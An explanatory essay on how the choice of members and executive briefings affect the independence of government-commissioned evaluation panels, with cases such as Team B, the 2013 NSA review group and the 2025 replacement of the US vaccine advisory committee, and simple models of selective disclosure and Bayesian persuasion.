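# Independence of government-commissioned evaluators and the influence of executive briefing on their findings

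## What government-commissioned evaluators are and what their independence consists of

A government-commissioned evaluator is a person, panel or body that a government asks to judge a programme, an event or a technology. Governments use such evaluators because they often lack the knowledge to judge the matter themselves, and because the public has little reason to trust a department's verdict on its own work. The arrangement has a built-in weakness because the executive (the president or ministers, their offices and the departments under them) usually picks the evaluators, and it holds much of the evidence.

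In a typical case from October 2026, a White House task force on AI adopted its charter and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose members the president appoints (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force named three areas for the report to cover: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days to finish its own work, so the council presumably has less. The report may well be sound, but readers will still want to know how far its findings are the council's own, and that depends on arrangements that may not appear in its text.

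*Independence*, a chapter of the auditing standards of the US Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit office), distinguishes the party that requests an audit from the party responsible for what is being audited. Auditors must be independent of the responsible party, but not necessarily of the requester. That works when a legislature orders an audit of a department. But when a minister commissions a review of the minister's own programme, the requester and the responsible party are the same office, so the evaluator has to be independent of the office that hired it.

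### Four kinds of evaluator

A one-off panel reports on a single question and then disbands. Britain's statutory public inquiries, which ministers set up under the Inquiries Act 2005, are one example. The House of Commons Library's *Statutory public inquiries* (2024) describes frequent disputes over who should chair them, what they should examine, and how much money and time they should have.

A standing advisory committee, such as PCAST, lasts for years and considers a series of questions. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) counted 1,021 federal advisory committees in the United States in fiscal year 2023, including some short-lived groups. Statutes required 58% of them, and presidential directives required 3%. The health department had 264 committees and the housing department had three.

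Contracted researchers, typically a university team or a consultancy, carry out a defined study for a fee. A testing body inside government runs its own tests with its own technical staff. One example is CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (earlier called CAISI and, before that, the AI Safety Institute). *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the US government now plans to evaluate cutting-edge AI models before the public can use them.

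Panels, advisory committees and contract researchers count as "outside" evaluators because they draw on people who do not hold regular government jobs. A government testing body does not count, even if its staff are honest. The threshold can be low, as FACA, the 1972 US law on advisory committees, generally applies to a group with even one member who is not a regular federal employee.

Being external also does not guarantee independence. In *The Logic of Evaluation Independence and Its Relevance to International Financial Institutions*, Picciotto points out that an external evaluator may depend on fees from the managers it is judging, while an internal unit that answers to the organisation's highest authority can be better shielded from those managers and know the programme better. He was writing about international lenders, where a board of member states oversees the management. The nearest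 equivalent in a national government is the legislature, and GAO accepts legislative auditors of executive programmes on much the same reasoning. A testing body in a commerce department has no such separation from the executive, so it may be poorly placed to judge the department's policy towards a company even if it is well placed to judge that company's product.

### From commission to published report

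The Evaluation Cooperation Group (ECG), formed by the evaluation heads of the international lenders, divides independence into four parts: the evaluation unit's place in the organisation, its behaviour, its protection from interference, and its avoidance of conflicts of interest. This division suits a permanent office. Examining each step of the work is more useful for a panel, which can be independent at one step and dependent at the next. The steps are setting the question, choosing the members, obtaining information, deliberating, drafting the report and releasing it.

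The work starts with the terms of reference, the written statement of what the evaluator is to examine and by when. An evaluator is independent at this step if it can alter the scope or the deadline, or can at least publish its objections to them. Many cannot alter either. Under the UK Government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), the commissioning body (the office that orders and receives the advice) sets the terms for most scientific committees, and a committee that objects to its terms raises its objections with that same body. GAO treats improper outside limits on an audit's scope, and unreasonable limits on its time, as threats to independence. Picciotto adds a subtler threat, that evaluators may be steered towards insignificant parts of a programme.

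Next, the appointing authority, which is a person or office, formally chooses the members. Independence at this step means that the people whose work is being evaluated do not choose the members, and that the members have no stake in the findings. The second condition is easier to write into rules. UNEG's *Norms and Standards for Evaluation* (2016), the common rules of the United Nations' evaluation offices, exclude anyone who has been directly responsible for the policy, design or management of the subject being evaluated, or who expects to be soon. Governments often fail to meet the first condition. In Britain, for example, the minister who sets up an inquiry also appoints its chair.

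Members then need facts, many of which come through briefing, meaning information that officials select and present. An evaluator is independent in its information if it can get the information it requests, can question people whom officials did not suggest, and learns when someone has withheld information. ECG's checklist covers access to staff, records, project sites, and outside partners and clients. Under the more modest UK code, the secretariat (the staff who schedule meetings, gather papers and often draft the report) should find relevant material inside the department as far as possible, and should tell the chair, with reasons, when the department withholds information. The committee may then list the refusals in its report. These provisions help with open refusals but do little against selective disclosure, in which officials give true information but omit evidence that points the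 other way, because the chair and the secretariat may not know that the missing material exists.

Deliberation is independent if members can argue, change their minds and dissent without anyone from the commissioning body steering or deterring them. In Britain the secretariat commonly comes from the commissioning body. Under the code, it must support the committee impartially but should also keep colleagues in the department informed of the nature of the committee's discussions, and these duties are in tension. Ministers may attend as observers if the published minutes set out what they contributed, but the minutes do not show what members chose not to say in front of them.

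Officials can correct errors in a draft and dispute its conclusions, and the evaluator is still independent if it decides what to do about their comments. GAO treats outside authority to overrule auditors on a report's content as a threat to independence. *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* (Sherman and Strang, 2009) describes a case in which a comment alone added a major finding to a report. The two criminologists ran British trials of restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims, while Joanna Shapland of Sheffield University served as independent evaluator. The government invited them to comment on her draft. Sherman objected that it measured whether offenders were reconvicted but not how often, and Shapland added the analysis he proposed. It showed 27% fewer reconvictions across the seven trials, a statistically significant result. Shapland made the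 decision herself, so by this test she stayed independent, and the added analysis made the report more complete. But the suggestion came from people with an interest in the programme, and a critic with the same access might have suggested something else.

Release is independent if the evaluator decides when its report appears and in what form. UNEG gives that power to an organisation's head of evaluation, and under the UK code scientific advice should normally become public when the department receives it. For British inquiries, by contrast, section 25 of the Inquiries Act makes the minister responsible for publication, though the minister can pass the task to the chair, according to the legal affairs magazine The Justice Gap. Delaying a report can do as much harm as deleting parts of it, because a report that comes out after a decision is of no use to the people making it.

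Security of tenure affects each of these steps. It means that nobody can remove evaluators, or damage their careers, for reaching an unwelcome finding. Members of US advisory committees mostly lack it. Moy (2005) notes in *Political and Professional Considerations in the Appointment of Advisory Committee Members* that they serve "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them unless a statute or directive provides otherwise. British ministers can end an inquiry or dismiss its chair. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told a House of Lords committee that these powers were a concern but that there had been no interference. An unused power may still make members cautious, though that effect seems hard to measure. The equivalent worry for contract researchers is whether they will get another contract.

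### Independence, impartiality and being right

People often confuse independence with several related ideas, and a hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. Suppose a ministry has built a flood barrier and wants a panel to judge whether it is safe.

Suppose a minister picks three engineers to evaluate a barrier they have already praised. They correctly find that it is safe, even though the panel is not independent. But the public has less reason to rely on the finding, because the same engineers might have approved an unsafe barrier.

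Now suppose a national academy chooses the panel, and its members have full freedom to write and publish and hold posts that the minister cannot interfere with. The ministry gives them inspection records showing no defects in the northern gates but doesn't mention cracks in the southern ones. The panel honestly and unanimously approves the barrier, which then fails. The panel was independent at every step except that it relied on the ministry for information. It may be partly to blame if a competent engineer would have asked about the southern gates. Picciotto lists skill, sound methods and adequate resources among the things a good evaluation needs besides independence.

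UNEG treats impartiality, which concerns the evaluator's own mind, as a separate norm from independence. An engineer with a secure post and full access is independent, but is still partial if he has decided in advance to condemn the barrier. A ministry inspector who reports the cracks even though the minister could sack him tomorrow is impartial without being independent. GAO uses somewhat different terms. It distinguishes independence of mind, which is close to UNEG's impartiality, from independence in appearance, the absence of circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the auditor's objectivity. In GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, both fall under the wider heading of objectivity.

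Expertise is knowledge of the subject, while balance is the range of views in a group. Three hydraulic engineers from the same school could have plenty of expertise and no balance. Moy, drawing on legal scholars, warns that people in the same subspecialty develop similar biases, and that technical panels make policy judgments without admitting it. For example, someone has to decide how sure the engineers must be that a crack is dangerous before the ministry closes the barrier, and an engineering degree gives no special authority to decide that.

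Independence is therefore valuable for its effects. UNDP (2021), the UN's development agency, treats it as a way to reduce real and perceived bias. It says that different situations call for different levels of independence and that there is no blueprint for the best level. A panel evaluating a routine technical matter probably needs less independence than one evaluating a minister's flagship scheme.

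### Why a convenient finding proves little

Critics often take a finding that pleases the government as a sign of influence. The inference is weak, because the government may be right.

Made-up numbers can illustrate how weakly a favourable finding indicates that a panel is compliant. Suppose an independent panel approves 90% of sound programmes and 20% of unsound ones, while a compliant panel approves 98% and 70%. If four in five programmes under review are sound, the independent panel approves 76% of them all and the compliant panel about 92%. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a panel was compliant should raise that to about 55% after a favourable finding. If only one programme in five is sound, the observer should raise it to about 69%. How suspicious to be therefore depends heavily on how good the programme was, which is what the panel was supposed to establish. Adverse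 findings are more informative. If four in five programmes are sound, an independent panel is about three times as likely as a compliant one to issue an adverse finding.

Criminologists disagree about why evaluations in which a programme's developers take part often report better results than independent ones. Manuel Eisner set out two explanations, a "cynical" one in which developers slant the analysis and a "high fidelity" one in which they make sure staff deliver the programme properly. Sherman and Strang replied that there are others. Developers may choose sites where the programme is likely to go well, and independent evaluators may have a bias of their own, since debunking a popular programme attracts attention. Sherman and Strang report that, of 12 restorative justice trials, the eight analysed by independent evaluators found more benefit than the four they had analysed themselves.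 They had developed the programme, so they had reason to favour this argument, and 12 trials are few. But they are right that a gap between two sets of findings does not show which set is biased, and this applies to governments as much as to anyone.

Better evidence has to come from outside the finding itself. The cleanest test would give two panels the same question but different members or different briefings. Governments have little incentive to pay for that, so researchers mostly compare existing studies. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) did this for education programmes in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* and found the gap described in the title. The result may not apply to government-commissioned studies, however, and better programme delivery in the developer-commissioned studies may explain part of the gap.

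Documents can provide more specific evidence about a particular panel. Successive drafts, read alongside officials' comments, show who changed what, and under the UK code the secretariat should keep a version history when a committee settles a text over several meetings. Readers seldom see such records unless they ask for them. Sherman and Strang say that almost none of the details they gave about their own shifting roles had ever appeared in a written report on the research. After a court case, a leak or the opening of archives, readers can compare what officials held with what they passed on, though this may come years too late to affect the decision.

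Surveys of evaluators can reveal pressure that nobody wrote down. But those who choose to answer may not be representative, and they can report only the influence they noticed. If someone had surveyed the second flood-barrier panel before the barrier failed, its members would have said that the ministry cooperated fully.

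## How the choice of members shapes a panel's findings

A government can influence a panel by choosing its members. Even if the members are honest and officials say nothing to them about what to conclude, their report may still be close to what the government wanted.

### The argument and where it can fail

Whoever chooses a panel's members largely determines its finding if four premises are true: experts hold different views before the panel starts work, the appointing authority knows who holds which view, it can choose members on that basis, and the panel's finding follows the views its members arrived with. Each premise fails in some cases.

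Experts often agree, and when they do, the choice of members makes little difference. If a ministry asks whether a steel beam meets its rated strength, almost any competent engineers will test it and give the same answer. Members' prior views matter more when the evidence is thin or the question includes a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

Critics may also overestimate how much officials know about the views of the people they appoint. A professor who has given evidence to legislators for twenty years has a public position, but many specialists have never commented publicly on the question a panel will face. Officials then have to guess from a candidate's employer, former colleagues or party, and they may guess wrong.

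Even when officials know candidates' views, they may be unable or unwilling to choose members on that basis. FACA requires a committee's members to represent a fair range of views, and a panel of a minister's friends will persuade few people. Some officials simply want to know the answer. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020) gives the example of Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency under George W. Bush. She asked an advisory committee to check the career staff's work on a stricter limit for arsenic in drinking water. The committee affirmed the staff's findings, and she adopted the limit.

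The claim that findings follow members' prior views has the least direct evidence. Members read, argue and care about their reputations, and some change their minds. Feinstein and Hemel point out that members may side with an agency's civil servants against the political appointee who put them on the panel. But even when members are open to changing their minds, their prior views influence which evidence they find convincing and how much more of it they ask for.

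### Five forms of executive involvement

A hypothetical example helps compare the ways the executive can affect membership. Suppose 30% of a large pool of qualified people hold a particular view. A panel of five decides by majority, and each member votes for the view they arrived with. If p is the share of the pool that holds the view, a randomly drawn panel has a majority for it with probability 10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵, which is about 16% when p is 0.3.

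When the executive appoints a panel directly, as it does with the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), it can choose members who already hold the view it favors. This is the most powerful form of involvement but also the most visible, because everyone knows who chose the members.

Informal consultation over names is harder to see. A chair or an academy formally chooses the members, but first shows a list to officials, who remark that certain people would be difficult to work with. Suppose these remarks remove half of the people who disagree with the view. In a pool of 100, the 30 people who hold the view remain, along with 35 of the other 70. The share who hold it rises from 30% to 46%, and a random draw from the smaller pool produces a majority who hold it about 43% of the time. The chair can still truthfully say that she drew the names at random and that nobody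 told any member what to think.

A veto lets the executive reject a candidate someone else has proposed. This power is limited if the executive can use it only once and has no say over the replacement.

Requiring a security clearance shrinks the pool of experts and can favour one view without anyone intending it. Clearances go mostly to people who have worked for the government or its contractors. If people who hold the view are twice as likely to have a clearance as people who don't, they again make up 46% of the cleared experts, just as if officials had screened the list.

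Most members of US advisory committees lack secure tenure, as Moy noted, so even after a panel has formed, an official can dismiss an opponent and appoint a supporter in their place. The figures below do not include any effect of dismissals on the members who stay.

| Arrangement | Majority on a panel of five | Majority on a panel of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the whole pool | 16% | 10% |
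| One opponent vetoed, replacement drawn at random | 26% | 15% |
| Half of all opponents screened out of the pool | 43% | 41% |
| Clearance twice as common among supporters | 43% | 41% |
| One opponent removed, supporter put in the seat | 47% | 27% |
| Direct appointment of supporters only | 100% | 100% |

Enlarging the panel reduces the effect of a veto or a single removal but does almost nothing to correct a skewed pool of candidates. Reformers worried about quiet consultation should therefore examine how the candidate list was drawn up before asking for more seats.

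Real panels often aim for consensus, and a couple of determined dissenters can soften a report even if they would lose a vote. Screening makes it more likely that a panel has too few dissenters to do this. In the example, the chance that at least four of the five members hold the view rises from 3% to 14%.

One panel's membership cannot prove that anyone screened the pool, because a fair draw would produce the same majority about one time in six. A pattern of such majorities across many panels would be better evidence.

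### What is known about members' leanings

To look for such a pattern, Feinstein and Hemel drew a random sample of 2,500 from the 334,248 people who served on US advisory committees between fiscal years 1997 and 2017, leaving out grant-review panels. Research assistants matched the names by hand to a database that places campaign donors on a left-right scale based on whom they gave money to, and found scores for 1,081 members. Most scores fall between −2 (most liberal) and 2 (most conservative), with a standard deviation of one among donors.

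Members leaned left under Democratic presidents and, for the most part, right under Republican ones. New appointees were 0.611 points more conservative under a president with George W. Bush's politics than under one with Barack Obama's. That is close to the 0.626 points between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. The gap is well under one standard deviation, so many appointees under either party would have fit in among the other's. Feinstein and Hemel found no similar link with the politics of Congress, even for committees that Congress had created.

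Feinstein and Hemel also found that administrations relied more on policy committees at agencies whose civil servants disagreed with them. Democratic administrations did so at departments with conservative staff, such as the Pentagon, and Republican ones at agencies with liberal staff, such as the EPA. This suggests that political appointees use committees as a second source of expertise when they distrust their civil servants. However, the measure of civil servants' views is rough, because Feinstein and Hemel applied the results of a 2007–2008 survey to all 21 years of their study.

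The study has larger limits. About 57% of the sampled members had no score because they had too few recorded donations, and they may be less partisan than the rest. Feinstein and Hemel doubt this but cannot check it. Donations show a person's general politics, which may be a poor guide to their views on arsenic or missile accuracy. Some of the swing may also occur because experts turn down invitations from presidents they dislike. Most importantly, the study measured who sat on committees, not what the committees found. It is good evidence that the fair balance requirement has not stopped administrations from appointing sympathetic people, but it does not show how much those people affected the findings.

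Other counts use employers instead of donations. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientific Integrity of Federal Advisory Committees* (2020) reports that the share of members of the EPA's Science Advisory Board who came from universities fell from 79% in 2017 to 47% in 2020. The share from industry rose from 6% to 22%, and the share from consultancies from 2% to 16%. The Union is an advocacy group that opposed these changes, but the counts are simple. However, an employer is only a rough guide to a person's opinions, and a board with more industry scientists could in principle be better balanced.

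### Team B and the Soviet threat

The best-known case of a panel with one-sided membership began in 1975. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed that the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. It proposed that outside experts study the agencies' secret data to see whether they reached different conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off. His successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

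The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) reports that members of the board took an active role in choosing the outsiders, so the commissioning body helped pick people who would test its own suspicion. Two of the three panels dealt with technical questions. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third, which dealt with Soviet objectives and is what people usually mean by "Team B". CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists two generals and the young analyst Paul Wolfowitz among those who attended from the start. According to Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, a hostile profile of the group, Pipes later said he had chosen Wolfowitz because Richard Perle, then a Senate aide, recommended him so highly.

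Team B concluded that within ten years Soviet leaders might well expect enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. The Senate committee judged that the panel's composition had predetermined this conclusion. It judged the two technical panels more favorably, which had a useful exchange with the agencies' analysts. This difference fits the argument that selection shapes findings, since members' prior views should affect estimates of missile accuracy less than judgments about Soviet leaders' intentions.

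Three senators added separate views and disagreed about the choice of members. Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan answered that the panel was meant to find out why earlier estimates had gone wrong, so it made sense to pick people who had doubted them. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had criticised the panel's quality while declining to say whether the panel was right.

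Later evidence mostly contradicted Team B. It predicted 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by 1984, and the real figure was 235. It also expected a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a retrospective chapter, concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. The CIA published that chapter and was Team B's main target, so Soviet records are a useful check. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used such records to study missile accuracy. Before Team B, US agencies estimated that half of the warheads on the newest Soviet missiles would land within about 470 metres of their targets. Afterwards, they generally assumed about 400 metres. The Soviet figure was 650 to 700 metres, so the official estimate already overstated the missiles' accuracy and then became less accurate still.

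It is uncertain how much of that movement Team B caused. Podvig believes the panel influenced official estimates of Soviet intentions. The CIA chapter describes the panel's direct effect as small and attributes later changes in the force estimates to new evidence.

Biased selection may also not explain all of the errors, because the regular estimators, who came from agencies with a broad range of views, overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles too. In the 1960s they had underestimated the size of the Soviet missile force. Their 1964 estimate predicted 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, when there turned out to be 1,371 launchers. The board therefore had a legitimate complaint, and Moynihan's defence has some merit. A panel of known sceptics can test an official view well, as long as readers treat its report as the case for one side. The Team B report, as reproduced in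 the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which defends the exercise, carries a note describing it as one part of an experiment in competitive analysis. But the public first learned of the conclusions through press leaks, which the Senate committee called garbled and one-sided.

### Two reviews of surveillance

Judged by its origins alone, the group that reviewed US surveillance in 2013 was unpromising. President Obama called for the review after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Review Group* (2013) names the five members: Richard Clarke, Michael Morell, Geoffrey Stone, Cass Sunstein and Peter Swire. Four of them had held posts in the executive, and Morell had been deputy director of the CIA until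 that month.

The support arrangements looked just as bad. The group worked in offices lent by the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA, and coordinated its press statements with his press office. CBS News' *Independent NSA spying review not so independent* describes the group as effectively an arm of his office. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Exclusive Clapper memo reveals rationale behind NSA review group secrecy* reports that he also signed a memo exempting the group from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). The group had to deliver its findings to the president through him.

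In December 2013 the five members nevertheless reached two conclusions that the agencies did not welcome. They recommended that the government stop holding bulk phone records and leave them with phone companies or another private party, which officials could search only with a court order. They also concluded that the programme had not been essential to preventing attacks.

This case is a good counterexample to the idea that executive appointment produces a compliant report, but it has two limits. The members were less alike than their careers suggest, since Stone was a constitutional scholar known for his work on civil liberties. Also, people within the executive want different things, so a panel can defy some of them while pleasing others. The president who chose the members was under public pressure to change the programme, so a recommendation for moderate reform may have suited him even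 if it didn't suit the intelligence agencies. In January 2014 the White House said that its reforms included a majority of the group's recommendations, according to the text in CIO's *Full text President Obama intelligence directive*.

Britain's Bulk Powers Review of 2016 is harder to interpret. While Parliament was considering a surveillance bill, the government asked David Anderson, a barrister who was then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, whether the intelligence agencies needed powers to collect data in bulk. The evidence was secret, so Anderson and the three specialists who worked with him all needed security clearance. Robert Nowill had spent much of his career at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and Gordon Meldrum had been director of intelligence at the National Crime Agency. Cathryn McGahey was a barrister who had acted as a special advocate, a cleared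 lawyer who represents someone shut out of secret hearings. The team found a proven operational case for three of the four powers. For the fourth, bulk hacking, it found a distinct case that was not yet proven.

The campaign group Liberty complained that former insiders had been marking their own homework. Anderson defended his team by saying the work needed people experienced enough to question the agencies closely. Both may be right, because a former GCHQ engineer is more likely than an outsider to notice an official's evasive answer, but also more likely to have concluded long ago that the work is valuable. The clearance requirement makes it hard to find people who have the expertise but have not already reached that conclusion. Liberty exaggerated, since only Nowill had worked for one of the three intelligence agencies whose powers were at issue, and McGahey had experience of contesting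 the government's secret evidence. But it is impossible to tell from the finding alone whether a team with different backgrounds would have agreed.

### The replacement of the US vaccine advisers

The closest thing to an experiment in changing a panel's members came in June 2025, when the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) and appointed new ones. ACIP advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines, and its votes affect what insurers must cover. Kennedy called the old members a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026).

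Most of the committee's new members had criticised vaccines. NPR's *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies* (2026) reports that the committee went on to recommend against universal hepatitis B vaccination at birth. The new membership is the obvious explanation, since the committee's role was the same and the research on hepatitis B had presumably not changed much, but it may not be the only one. The newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, alleges that presenters at the new committee's meetings used evidence selectively and that CDC scientists could not present their own data. If so, the members and the information they received changed at the same time, and the effects are hard to separate.

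In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of recommended childhood vaccinations from 16 to 10 without a committee vote, even though the panel was sympathetic.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, suspended 13 of the 15 current appointments, all the new committee's votes and the January cut, according to Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026). He wrote that only six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience in vaccines. He also found that the committee was not fairly balanced, as FACA requires, and that the department had skipped its normal vetting when it replaced the whole membership in about two days.

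Kennedy's supporters also use the word "balance". In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, the lawyer Siri argues that the old members cared almost entirely about promoting vaccines, so the new ones moved the committee towards balance. He also complains that government lawyers never gave the court the new members' CVs. If so, the judge counted the experts from limited evidence. The two sides also disagree partly because they use different criteria. Kennedy objected to financial ties with industry, while the judge looked at expertise and at how the department made the appointments. A committee can improve on one of these and get worse on another. But members without vaccine experience are poorly placed to correct whatever was wrong with the old committee.

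The government appealed in May (Techdirt, *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling*, 2026). In June it asked the appeals court to speed up the case, and the medical groups replied that the department had itself stalled for months (Law360, *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*). Siri says the appeal covers only the suspended appointments, so the votes and the January cut would stay suspended even if the government won. At an October hearing, one of the appeals judges said he could not tell what authority the order was based on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). A government lawyer told the court that Kennedy wanted to rebuild the committee but feared any new version would end up back in court, according to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, published by Children's Health Defense, a group that has tried to join the case.

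The appeal was still pending at the end of October, when the department invited nominations for new members, with a deadline of 31 December. Demasi notes in *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP* that the invitation leaves open whether the department will replace the whole panel or fill only some of the seats.

A court that suspends a badly chosen panel cannot easily replace it with a good one, and in the meantime the United States has had no working vaccine committee. ACIP has not met since December 2025, and new products are waiting for its advice. In August 2026 regulators approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. If the committee does not recommend it by the end of the year, insurers will not have to cover it until at least January 2029, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which summarises a report in The Guardian.

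## How briefings by the executive shape a panel's findings

Even if a panel's members were chosen by fair lottery, the panel would get most of its facts from officials. The department that runs a programme usually holds the test results and records, and employs the staff who understand them. Its officials decide what the panel reads and whom it meets, and those decisions can change a finding even if no one lies.

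### The mechanisms

Selective disclosure is the simplest mechanism. In the flood-barrier example, every record the ministry supplied was genuine, so checking them for accuracy would not have revealed the cracks in the southern gates.

The way officials frame a question affects how panel members interpret the evidence they receive. Officials can ask a panel whether there is any reason to close the barrier, or whether there is enough evidence to keep it open. Under the first question, any remaining doubt counts in the ministry's favour.

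The order of briefings matters because people form a tentative view early and interpret later evidence in light of it. Newswise describes experiments in which Carlson and Russo gave 126 students a mock civil case to read and 122 a mock criminal case. The students first watched a court video warning jurors against hasty conclusions. After each piece of evidence, they recorded which side it favoured and which side they were leaning towards. They tended to read new evidence as supporting the side they already favoured. Hearing from critics later may not correct this. In four experiments, *When negative evidence increases confidence* (2002) found that a weak case for one side often made people more confident in the other, especially if the other side's case was strong and came first. If a department briefs a panel for two days and its critics get twenty minutes at the end, the critics' case may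 therefore seem weak and make the panel more confident in the department's.

Officials can also steer a panel towards reviewing the agency's procedures instead of the object those procedures are meant to check. They might show that qualified inspectors checked a barrier three times and that a senior engineer signed each report. The panel can truthfully find that the process was thorough, and the public will take this to mean that the barrier is safe. But if all three inspections used the same method, they could all have missed the same crack. Panels often settle for reviewing the procedure because that takes days, while examining the object may take months. This problem also arose in the 1993 review of Skipjack, a secret US encryption method.

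Reliance on agency staff makes it easier for the executive to shape a panel's findings. Panel members usually have other jobs, while the secretariat works on the review full time, so the staff decide which papers the panel reads first and which witnesses it has time to hear. Staff on loan from the department will probably return to it and may not want to be known for finding evidence that embarrassed it. Relying on them doesn't always produce a compliant report, as the 2013 review of US surveillance showed.

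A short deadline limits how many times a panel can ask the department for more information. If the department takes two weeks to answer a request, a panel with six weeks can make two or three requests in sequence, and the first will probably be too general to produce anything that embarrasses the department.

Secrecy keeps a briefing from the people best able to notice what it omits. A retired inspector might notice at once that the ministry's papers leave out the southern gates, but the panel can't show him the papers if they are classified. Critics can't rebut the briefing either, because they haven't seen it.

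Finally, officials may sit in on the discussion. This inhibits members, and it may also make junior staff reluctant to contradict a superior in the room when the panel questions them.

### A slanted test that deceives nobody

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a briefer can influence a panel even if the panel reasons well and knows what the briefer wants. Its example is a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, but the same numbers work for an official who wants a panel to endorse a system.

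Suppose the official and the panel both initially think a system has a 30% chance of being safe, and the panel will endorse it if that chance reaches 50%. The panel would never endorse without further evidence, and would endorse 30% of the time if it saw the results of a perfect test. The official instead designs a test that every safe system passes and that 3/7 of unsafe systems also pass. Out of 100 systems, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A panel that sees a pass correctly works out that the chance of safety is 30 in 60, which just meets its 50% threshold. It therefore endorses 60% of the time, although it knows that 70% of such systems are unsafe.

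The official gets the most endorsements when 3/7 of unsafe systems pass the test. If a share q of unsafe systems pass, the chance that a system with a pass is safe is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q), which is at least 0.5 only if q is no more than 3/7. The panel would ignore the test if q were higher, and would endorse fewer systems if q were lower.

Suppose each unsafe system has one of seven equally common faults, and the test checks for only four of them. Then 3/7 of unsafe systems pass. This requires no trickery, since the official can tell the panel exactly which faults the test covers.

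With this test, the official raises the panel's endorsement rate from zero to 60% without making its judgments more accurate. Without the test, the panel would reject all 100 systems and be right 70% of the time. With it, the panel correctly rejects 40 systems, correctly endorses 30 and wrongly endorses 30, so it is still right 70% of the time.

The panel's main protection in this model is a stricter standard. The highest endorsement rate the official can reach is the starting probability divided by the panel's threshold, here 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the panel required 90% confidence, the ceiling would fall to 33%, and only one endorsed system in ten would be unsafe. Robertson extends the example to a judge who particularly dislikes convicting an innocent person, and finds that persuasion becomes less effective. In the panel's case, if members feel that a wrong endorsement is twice as bad as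 a correct verdict is good, the threshold rises to 75% and the ceiling falls to 40%. If officials use framing to persuade the panel to endorse at 40% confidence, the ceiling rises to 75%.

The model makes the demanding assumption that the official must report whatever the test shows. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) likewise ties the 60% figure to a prosecutor who can commit to an experiment in advance. An official who could announce a pass regardless of the result would have no influence over a rational panel, because the announcement would carry no information. A department that publishes its test procedure beforehand and releases every result comes fairly close to meeting this assumption, but one that gives a private slide presentation does not. The model shows that control over the design of evidence is enough to influence a careful panel, but not how often officials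 use that control.

### Why withholding should fail, and when it works

Theory also offers a reason to worry less about officials who simply hide bad results. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she assumes the worst about it, so his best strategy is to disclose everything.

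Suppose a system has a safety score from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and officials know the score. If officials stayed silent whatever the score, the average score behind silence would be 3, so officials with a 4 or a 5 would do better to disclose. The average behind silence would then fall to 2, giving officials with a 3 a reason to disclose. That would lower the average to 1.5, so officials with a 2 would disclose as well. Only officials with a 1 would stay silent, and the panel could infer their score from their silence.

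According to this argument, a panel should be suspicious of each gap in a selective briefing, and officials who expect that suspicion should leave no gaps. The argument has some force in practice, since an engineer who asks for the southern gates' records and gets no answer has reason to suspect that they show a problem.

However, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016) showed in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* that full disclosure breaks down when the panel doesn't know what information officials have, because officials with bad news can pass for officials with no news. Their opening example is Alberto Gonzales, then US attorney general, who told a 2007 Senate hearing 64 times in four hours that he couldn't recall the answer. The senators doubted him but had no way to check his memory.

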